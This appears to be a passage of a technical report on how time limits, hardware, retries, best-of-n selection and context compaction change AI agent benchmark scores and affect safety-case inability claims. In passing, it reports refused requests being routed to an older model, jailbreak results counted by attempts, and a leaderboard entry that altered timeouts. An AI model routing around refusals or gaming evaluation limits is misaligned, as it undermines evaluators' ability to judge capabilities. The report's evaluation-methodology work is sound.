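Unlike a token cap, a wall-clock cap counts delays that the agent can't control. Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to solve a task. In each step, the model takes 10 seconds to reply and a command takes 5 seconds to run, so the agent finishes in 15 minutes. If the provider's servers are busy and each reply takes 15 seconds, the same work uses the same number of tokens but takes 20 minutes, and a 15-minute cap stops the agent after 45 steps. A slow processor or a long compilation would also delay the agent.

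The delay can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han ran two models on their own servers, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other harnesses because of how its prompts interacted with the server's cache. They gave Claude Code twice as much time because, under equal time limits, it would have had time for about half as many steps.

Larger models tend to be slower, so a time limit can affect them more. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a model with 31 billion parameters and added delays to imitate a slow server. The time limit stopped 12.6% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for a much smaller model on a workstation.

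Short time limits can account for many failures. Under the default limits of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the harnesses did not all run the same models. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which gave each run five hours, only 3.8% of all runs reached the limit.

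Evaluators can use long runs to simulate shorter time limits, as they can with token limits. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored finished attempts on reasoning problems at 17 shorter time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, at least one of the shorter limits preserved 99% of the accuracy.

### Terminal-Bench's time limits

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, task contributors set the time, memory and processor limits based on their own use. Buchanan and colleagues found that some limits were so tight that even the reference solution or the grading program could run out of memory or disk space. Version 2.1 raised the limits on such tasks to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This makes the tasks possible, but an agent may need more because it has to find the solution as well as run it.

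Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives the agent eight hours on every task, 32 times the 15-minute median limit that McFadyen and colleagues found in an earlier version. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. They report that frontier models now rarely or never time out. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

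Developers who enter the leaderboard can't choose their own limits. For the first version, Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* required the default timeouts. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), an entry from OpenBlock Labs seemed to have earned first place until the maintainers noticed it had changed the timeouts. They compared this to giving one student more time in an exam. A later notice from Terminal-Bench lists the case as cheating, though OpenBlock said it hadn't known about the rule and resubmitted soon afterwards.

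The maintainers now treat any change to an agent's time or hardware as a new major version, which means rerunning all the agents. An evaluator can't compare a product's published score on version 2.1 with a research harness's score on version 4.0, because the harness would have had much more time on most tasks and the tasks have changed.

### How hardware moves scores

Two agents with the same time limit can still have different amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested how much this matters on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of these resources. The evaluator sets a guaranteed amount and a maximum, and the system kills a container that exceeds its maximum memory. If the two amounts are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that was about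 to succeed.

Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six container resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no maximum. The success rate was 6 points higher with no maximum than under strict enforcement. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amounts, and to 0.5% with no maximum.

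Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended amounts, the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a solution. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. On a statistics task, for example, some models first installed many data science packages. Under the strict limit, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

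The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model replies more slowly when the servers are busy, but it has not measured this variation.

Hardware can therefore create a false gap between a product and a research harness. A customer may run Claude Code on a powerful workstation, while an evaluator runs a harness in a small container with strict resource limits. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Claims that a model cannot do a task call for the same caution, since an attacker can rent a larger machine.

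### Three harnesses with 15 minutes per task

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each model attempted 50 tasks in each harness, for 300 runs in total. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Every run had a 15-minute limit. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a limit of 40 turns, but the test software could not set one for OpenCode.

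| Harness and model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Out of time | Out of turns | Hung | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Goose, MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 37,000 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1.15 million | 5 | No limit | 4 | 16 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1.55 million | 10 | No limit | 1 | 17 |
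| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 0.84 million | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 0.84 million | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The failure counts imply up to two fewer successes than the pass rates do, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the overall results. About a third of all failures came from the time or turn limit. OpenHands-SDK often ran out of turns, while OpenCode, which had no turn limit, ran out of time. Goose usually stopped by itself when it was stuck, except with MiniMax M2.5, where 15 of its 50 runs reached a limit.

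Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. Most of the 40-fold difference is probably an accounting error. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported figure is about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn. If Goose sent the whole history with every call, that figure would make its average prompt shorter than mini-SWE-agent's 800-token starting prompt, even though Goose loads a list of the project's files at the start. Goose's count almost certainly leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports tokens differently, but consider the ratio sound. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK count tokens the same way, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many per solved task as OpenHands-SDK.

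The largest gap in pass rates was 8 points, or four tasks, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5. Goose ran out of turns eight times in that comparison, and OpenCode could not, so the turn limit may have caused some of the gap. It is less likely to have caused the whole gap, because most of the OpenCode runs that went beyond 40 turns seem to have failed anyway. Vats and Golev deliberately treated the limits as part of each harness. That makes sense for a customer who will use the default settings, but an evaluator can raise the turn limit.

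### Three harnesses on 642 repair tasks

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. After correcting the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they ran three open-weight models on all 642 remaining tasks in three harnesses. Each run had a 50-minute limit. Mini-SWE-agent also killed any command that took longer than 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
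|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored about the same in every harness. The 30-second command limit did not noticeably hurt them, even though testing, building and checking code took up 30% to 58% of their time. In mini-SWE-agent, the models could start a long job in the background and wait for it. But Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other harnesses, and a command limit can't explain this because Pi had none.

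Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success came from each source. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. The harness's share is small, but it corresponds to average pass rates across the three models of 92.2% in Pi, 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% in OpenCode. A gap of 3 points could decide a close safety case. Inkling's gap was larger than the average, and the tasks were so easy for the other two models that no harness could have improved their scores much.

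The harness had a bigger effect on token use, at least for Kimi K3, which used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. The runs had no token cap, so this difference did not affect the score. A cap of 2 million tokens per task would probably have stopped many more runs in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi, and the evaluator might have concluded that Pi was the better harness. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three harnesses, so the same cap would have affected its runs about equally in each.

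The time limit was also looser than it looks, because Dan and colleagues repeated any run that failed after reaching it, with fewer runs going on at once. This gave slow runs a second chance. The test therefore shows how the harnesses compare when they have plenty of time, but provides little evidence about how they would compare with less.

The rule for scoring unfinished runs can matter as much as the limit. In a separate test by Dan and colleagues, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of them still passed because the grader scored whatever changes the agent had made by then. If the grader had counted every timeout as a failure, the model's score would have fallen from 94.9% to about 85%.

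### Two studies with larger effects

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found that a change in configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Both configurations ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a harness called Yuj. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when it filled the context window. The modified version shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself. Each attempt had a limit of 480 seconds and a context window of only 20,480 tokens.

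The context window was the limit that affected the results. Runs averaged 28 seconds in the control and 98 seconds in the modified version, both well below the 480-second limit. Lewis had also kept only the 169 of 187 tasks on which both versions produced a result in time, so the sample leaves out tasks where time was the problem. The modified version used about twice as many turns and tokens. Some of its gain therefore came from doing more work with the same model, which the control could not do because its context window was full.

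A window of 20,480 tokens is tiny by current standards. Claude Code's starting prompt alone would fill about four fifths of it. When Lewis enlarged the window to 43,008 tokens, the gap shrank to 76 solved tasks against 87. At 262,144 tokens, the control solved 102 tasks and the modified version solved 101.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a gap of up to 28 points between harnesses that limits probably didn't cause. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants with questions that often require searching the web or reading files. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions from the two easier of its three levels. One harness was ReAct, the second had the model act in turn as planner, actor and reviewer, and the third had it write a plan and then carry it out.

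On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in ReAct and 84% of the time in the harness with a reviewer. ReAct also cost the most to run. Averaged over the five models, it made 22 tool calls per attempt on these questions, compared with about 9 and 6 in the other two harnesses. But attempts took only one and a half to two and a half minutes on average, so few of them probably ran out of time.

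The size of the gap is uncertain because the harnesses had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two raised Opus 4.7's odds of a correct answer by similar factors compared with ReAct, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools they shared could explain much of the improvement.

A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models also ruined many attempts in which the agent tried to fetch a web page, mostly in the two planning harnesses. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The 28-point figure may be too high, because questions that required more browsing were probably more likely to trigger the fault. The 14-point figure is probably too low, because some of the ruined attempts would have succeeded.

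### Do tight limits separate harnesses?

Harnesses that do equally well with plenty of time and context may do very differently under a tight limit, because the one that uses up the limit faster has more runs cut off. The best way to test this is to compare the same harnesses under generous and tight limits. Buchanan and colleagues made this comparison, as did Lewis.

| Comparison | Gap under the tight limit | Gap under the loose limit |
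|---|---|---|
| Codex over Terminus-2, with GPT-5.4 | About 20 points, standard time | Mostly gone, up to 32 times as long |
| Codex over Terminus-2, with GPT-5.4 mini | 30 points, standard time | 5 points, up to 32 times as long |
| Lewis's modified version over control, SWE-bench Verified | 17 points, 20,480-token window | −1 point, 262,144-token window |
| Lewis's modified version over control, SWE-bench Pro | 13 points, 49,152-token window | −1 point, 262,144-token window |

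All four comparisons fit the pattern. The two from Lewis are less well controlled than they appear, because Lewis ran the different window sizes at different times and with somewhat different versions of the software. Lewis also used a third benchmark, FeatureBench. On it, the modified version still passed more of the required tests with the large window, 31% against 24% on average, although both versions fully solved only five tasks.

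Newer models show smaller gaps between harnesses than GPT-5.4 did under standard time limits. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus-2, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus-2. These models may work fast enough that the limits matter less, but the leaderboard has no runs with longer limits to confirm this.

The harness that uses the most of a resource reaches the cap first only if the cap limits that resource, so an evaluator can't infer from low token use that a harness will stay within a time limit. In Vats and Golev's test, Goose reported by far the fewest tokens, but with MiniMax M2.5 it reached the time and turn limits more often than any other combination of harness and model.

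Reaching a cap lowers an agent's score only if the agent would have succeeded with more budget. In one of Liu and Han's tests, nine of OpenCode's 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B reached the 96-minute limit, and six of those failed. When Liu and Han repeated the test with the much longer limit that Claude Code had, no runs timed out, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much as a typical successful one. These findings suggest that many of the runs that a cap stops are probably already stuck.

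The same model did lose tasks in OpenCode because of a less obvious limit, the maximum length of a single reply, which providers and harnesses set. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. When a reply hit the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended that way, and all but one of them failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which suggests the limit mattered but could still be chance.

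More time made no clear difference in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for and fix bugs in interactive software. Three models had between 20 and 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks and were told to keep working until the deadline. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 35.0% and 42.5% in five harnesses and did best in Codex.

Some large gaps between harnesses have no known connection to a time or step limit. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday tasks with emails, calendars and bills. According to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań*, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi, but worse in Claude Code. Differences in tools, instructions or training could explain these results, as could limits that the article does not mention.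 In Liu and Han's tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

### What small samples leave open

Several of these comparisons use only 40 to 50 tasks, so chance alone can produce a gap of several points. Liu and Han found that rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of their 45 hard tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the tasks in three runs in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

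These figures make it possible to estimate how many tasks a comparison needs. Let f be the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two runs, and d the true difference in pass rates. To detect the difference four times out of five, a standard paired test needs roughly

n = 7.84 × f / d²

tasks. If f is 13%, an 8-point difference takes about 160 tasks, a 5-point difference about 410, and a 3-point difference about 1,130. Vats and Golev had 50. Their largest gap was 8 points in OpenCode's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, so their results are compatible with no difference and with one large enough to reverse a safety decision. Even the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 would often miss a 3-point difference if outcomes varied that much between runs, although they vary less on easy tasks. Repeating each task several times would help, because it averages out some of the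 chance variation.

The samples are weakest for the tasks that matter most to a claim that a model can't do something. Vats and Golev had only six security tasks, and they ran each harness once per task with each model. Goose succeeded in one of its 12 attempts, and OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK succeeded in two each.

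## Experiments on retries, repeated submissions and best-of-n

An evaluator who runs each task five times can average the results, which makes the score more precise, or count the task as solved if any run succeeds, which makes the score higher. Developers have published both kinds of figure for the same benchmarks. If a product's score counts a success in any of several attempts and a harness's score comes from one attempt, the product will usually look better even if the two are equally good.

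### Four kinds of retry

Resending a failed request only corrects a fault in the test. Rerunning a crashed run does the same, provided the crash was unrelated to the agent's performance. McFadyen and colleagues set a limit of 90 minutes on each model call and reran every run that hit it. But evaluators may rerun failures more readily than successes, which inflates the score. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success, and the evaluator reruns half of its failed runs because their logs contain an error message. The expected score rises to 28% (20% + 80% × 50% × 20%), although the agent is no better. Dan and colleagues' reruns had a similar effect, because they reran runs that timed out and failed but kept the results of runs that timed out and passed.

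An agent that resubmits within a run keeps its history from one submission to the next. A fresh attempt begins with the original files and an empty history, so the agent is free of its earlier mistakes but has to read the code again. Both use more of the budget on the task, so an evaluator has to match them between a product and a harness.

Some evaluation changes combine repairs with a larger budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports leaving out 16 tasks that don't run reliably, which is a repair. It also reports that Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, and that scores rose significantly. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from the larger limits.

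A product can also hand a refused request to another model. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Claude Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal and continued with the older Opus 4.8. The results of those runs therefore reflect both models. An evaluator testing a claim that a model cannot do something would need a version of the model without those safeguards.

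### Submitting again within a run

In AISI's experiments with large token caps, the agent received a message after each submission inviting it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Runs with correctness feedback ended at the first correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points scores rose when McFadyen and colleagues allowed more than one submission.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without feedback | The same, with feedback |
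|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents solved about 53% of tasks with their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 66% without feedback and 69% with it, so most of the gain came from asking the agent to look again. A Claude Code user can do this by typing "are you sure?", but a harness that ends the run at the first submission gives the agent no chance to revise its work.

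The gains without feedback could be misleading, because the grader in effect picked each run's best answer for the agent. When the team scored these runs by their first or last submission instead, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The team found no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which must refer to the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. This fits the team's observation that models there kept a correct answer once they had it, so a user who takes the agent's final version would get the whole 12.7 points.

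The benefit of feedback was statistically significant only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It was largest on the exam, where agents had no tools and the verdict was their only outside information. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, because an agent that learns whether each answer is right could try the options one by one.

On the same two benchmarks, successful agents took slightly more submissions to reach the answer with feedback than without it. Feedback seems to have helped by keeping agents working when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

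Newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, probably because their first answers were more often right. SWE-Bench Pro showed almost no trend. Only six models were tested, so none of these trends is firm.

### When correctness feedback is fair

When a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test, the agent can check its work by rerunning the test after every edit. In a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the agent can't see the tests that determine its score during the run, so it has to create its own check. Anthropic describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing a script that reproduced a reported bug, changing the source code and rerunning the script. If the model misunderstands the bug report, such a script can pass even though the bug remains.

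Most users have something in between. An existing test suite shows whether a change has broken anything that used to work, but it often has no test for a newly reported bug. An evaluator who tells the agent whether it passed the hidden tests gives it better information than such a suite does. If the harness received those results and the product had only a visible test suite, the comparison would favour the harness.

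McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. In a safety test, how realistic the feedback is depends on what the attacker could see. Someone breaking into a server knows at once whether the attack worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may wait weeks to find out, and may not learn which step went wrong.

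Attackers also can't always try again. If the first failed intrusion alerts the defenders and they fix the weakness, the attacker gets only one attempt, however many tokens are left. But an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same software can fail as often as the budget allows.

### The arithmetic of fresh attempts

If every attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, then

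pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a selector picks a correct attempt 70% of the time when at least one exists, best-of-5 succeeds 47% of the time. A selector that chose at random would succeed 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

Several short attempts can succeed about as often as one long one. Suppose one long run has a 40% chance of success and uses the same inference budget as five short runs with a 10% chance each. The short runs have a pass@5 of 41%, so the two plans are about equal if the user can recognise a success without effort. With the 70% selector, the short runs' success rate drops to 29%.

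Success rates of about 20% occur in dangerous-capability tests. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network exercise, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If its true success rate was 20%, a test with one attempt would miss the capability 80% of the time, and a test with five attempts would miss it about a third of the time. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level.

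Putting the observed 20% into the formula slightly underestimates pass@5 on average when there are few runs. The standard estimator, which McFadyen and colleagues use, instead considers every way of choosing k of the n runs. If c runs succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For GPT-5.5, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. It is still very uncertain. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true chance between about 2.5% and 56%, which puts pass@5 anywhere from 12% to 98%.

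The first formula also applies only to a single task, or to tasks of equal difficulty. If an agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate and its pass@5 are both 20%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for the SRE-Bench benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula would have predicted 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts on most of the tasks it failed at first. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve nearly all the tasks it initially failed.

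An occasional failure does little to support an inability claim, because an attacker can overcome it by making more attempts. If the agent fails a task every time, the task may be beyond it, at least with that harness and budget.

### How well selectors choose

Studies of selectors report both best-of-n and pass@k for the same pool of attempts. *LatentSift* (2026) calls them Best@K and Oracle Pass@K. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates pass@k from the hidden test results, which its selectors never see, and stresses that it is "not a deployable selection rule".

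A selector can miss most of the gain available from multiple attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task from each of three models, all running in mini-SWE-agent. The models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, and at least one of them solved 84.4%. A selector based on a fourth model scored 78.2%. It achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the average and scored only 1.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, did alone.

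That selector picked a correct attempt on 93% of the tasks that had one, compared with 70% in the example above. But a random choice would have been correct on 90% of these tasks, because on most of them all or nearly all the attempts were correct. A selector's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often a random choice would succeed.

The choice of selector can also change a best-of-8 score by almost 9 points, even with the same agent, model and number of attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. With eight attempts and the study's own selector, which works through a simulated check before judging a patch, it solved 68.2%. With two older selectors, the scores were only 59.4% and 59.6%. One of these selectors stopped improving after about five attempts, and the other fluctuated from three onwards.

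### One budget split over ten runs

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether agents solve more tasks when a fixed number of tokens goes to one long run or is split across several short ones. They reused the ten runs they already had for each task and counted a task as solved if any run found a correct answer within its share of the budget. On Terminal-Bench, for example, they compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million.

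| Benchmark | Whole budget in one run | Same budget over ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | About 23,000 |

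Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, where agents work with tools for many steps, the gain was small and appeared only near the largest budgets. An agent needs a certain number of tokens to make progress on these tasks, and when a smaller budget was split across ten runs, none had enough. On the 12-problem FrontierMath benchmark, the gain was about a third of a problem.

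These small gains are more surprising because short runs allow more calls for the same number of tokens. A harness resends the history with every call, so early calls use fewer tokens than late ones. If the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, a budget of 10 million tokens covers 132 calls in one run, or 360 calls split evenly across ten runs. But the agents probably spent many of the extra calls rereading the same code.

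The gains would also be hard to achieve in practice. To match the single long run, a selector would have to find a correct run on 96% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that had one, and on 91% of those on Terminal-Bench. The selector in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reached 93% with three attempts per task, on a benchmark where most attempts succeed. However, an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked could get the full gain.

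Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, as did GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath. An evaluator who chose many short runs for an older model and kept that setup could therefore understate what its successor can do.

### Developers' multi-attempt scores in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and Google published two SWE-bench Verified scores for some models, one from a single attempt and one from several attempts with a selector choosing among them. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* and cover 489 of the 500 tasks. Google DeepMind listed both scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in June, and Anthropic published both for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

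| Model | One attempt | Several attempts and a selector | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 67.2% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |

For the higher Sonnet 4.5 score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. It used no information from the hidden tests. But it didn't say how many attempts it sampled, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute the extra 4.8 points took or give another harness the same budget. According to its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google sampled several attempts and had the model itself rescore them.

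The lower scores also came from runs with more than minimal budgets. Anthropic prompted Sonnet 4.5 to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. The 77.2% score is an average over ten trials, so it is more reliable than a single trial's score but not expected to be higher.

A pass@1 label doesn't always mean that the system made only one attempt. Google DeepMind described all its Gemini results as pass@1, including the one from multiple attempts, because the system submitted only one answer in the end, a definition that also covers best-of-100 scores.

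Makers of coding products also used selectors. For its leaderboard entry, Trae generated patches with three models from different companies, filtered them with regression tests and had another agent choose one. The score measures this whole process, so it doesn't show what a customer would get from one run of the product with one model.

### What current system cards disclose

Anthropic's headline coding scores in 2026 were averages of separate attempts. According to Digital Applied, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used five trials per task at maximum reasoning effort unless it noted otherwise. It took competitors' scores from their own publications. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that other developers' figures generally come from published results or public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. A row comparing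 developers' scores can therefore include results obtained under different rules about attempts, even if Anthropic applied one rule to all its own models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, by the number of attempts the attacker gets. With n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is pass@k from the defender's side, and an inability claim could use the same format.

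Many other sources give too little information for readers to match their inference budgets. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 28 didn't state how many submissions an agent could make per run, and 34 didn't state the number of runs per task. In its Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic gave both numbers for Terminal-Bench but neither for SWE-Bench Pro.

### Comparing best-of-n with a single run

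Anthropic got 77.2% with Sonnet 4.5, and 82.0% with the same model when it added extra attempts and a selector. If a company had published the 82.0% for its product and an evaluator had measured the 77.2% in a research harness, readers could wrongly blame the harness for the gap of almost 5 points.

Figures published by Verdent, which sells a coding agent, could lead to a similar mistake. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* reports that Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code scored 78% pass@1 and 86% pass@3 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and lists Anthropic's 77.2% in the same table. Someone who compared the 86% with the 77.2% would think that Claude Code scores about 9 points higher than Anthropic's simple harness. With one attempt each, the difference is less than 1 point, and the standard error with 100 tasks is about 4 points.

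Verdent's product solved 76.1% of all 500 tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, according to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Unlike Anthropic's similar 82.0%, the second figure required no selector, because Verdent counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts passed. A customer without the hidden tests would have to work out which attempt solved the task.

For a safety case, giving the extra attempts to the harness is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt in the harness and 35% in the product. The evaluator reports best-of-5 with the 70% selector for the harness and a single run for the product. The harness scores 47% and the product 35%, so the harness appears to be the stronger test. With five attempts and the same selector, the product would score 62%, and an attacker who could recognise a success would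 succeed 88% of the time.

Subtracting a few points from a best-of-n score doesn't adequately correct it, because the differences vary too much. They range from 4.8 to 7.6 points in the 2025 table and, depending on the selector, from 4.4 to 13.2 points for a single agent in *SWE-World*. An evaluator who counts only runs would also miss the choices among alternatives that Claude Code's workflows and Triframe make within a single run.

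## Experiments on context compaction and subagents

An agent on a long task can compact its history when the context window fills, or hand part of the work to subagents so the window fills more slowly. Claude Code and Codex have both features, while a simple research harness may have neither. In the experiments so far, compaction has mattered most on tasks too long for one window. Subagents have usually raised coding scores by a few percentage points while multiplying the cost.

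### How compaction works

After each turn, the harness compares the length of the history with a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the context window. Suppose an agent's history reaches the threshold after 150 steps of repairing a payment program. The harness then asks the model for a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the request covers what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any user constraints that should persist. The harness then discards the old history and starts a fresh context with its standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent can still open the program's files, but it no longer has the test output or its reasons for rejecting an earlier repair unless the summary includes them.

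Harnesses compact context in different ways. The one in *CompactionRL*, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), keeps the two most recent steps word for word. According to Rombaut's survey, when Codex compacts in the middle of a turn, it puts its initial instructions in the position used in the model's training. Gemini CLI was the only agent in that survey that checked its own compaction.

An agent may compact its context many times during a long run. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more information. The agent also has to write each summary before it knows which details it will need.

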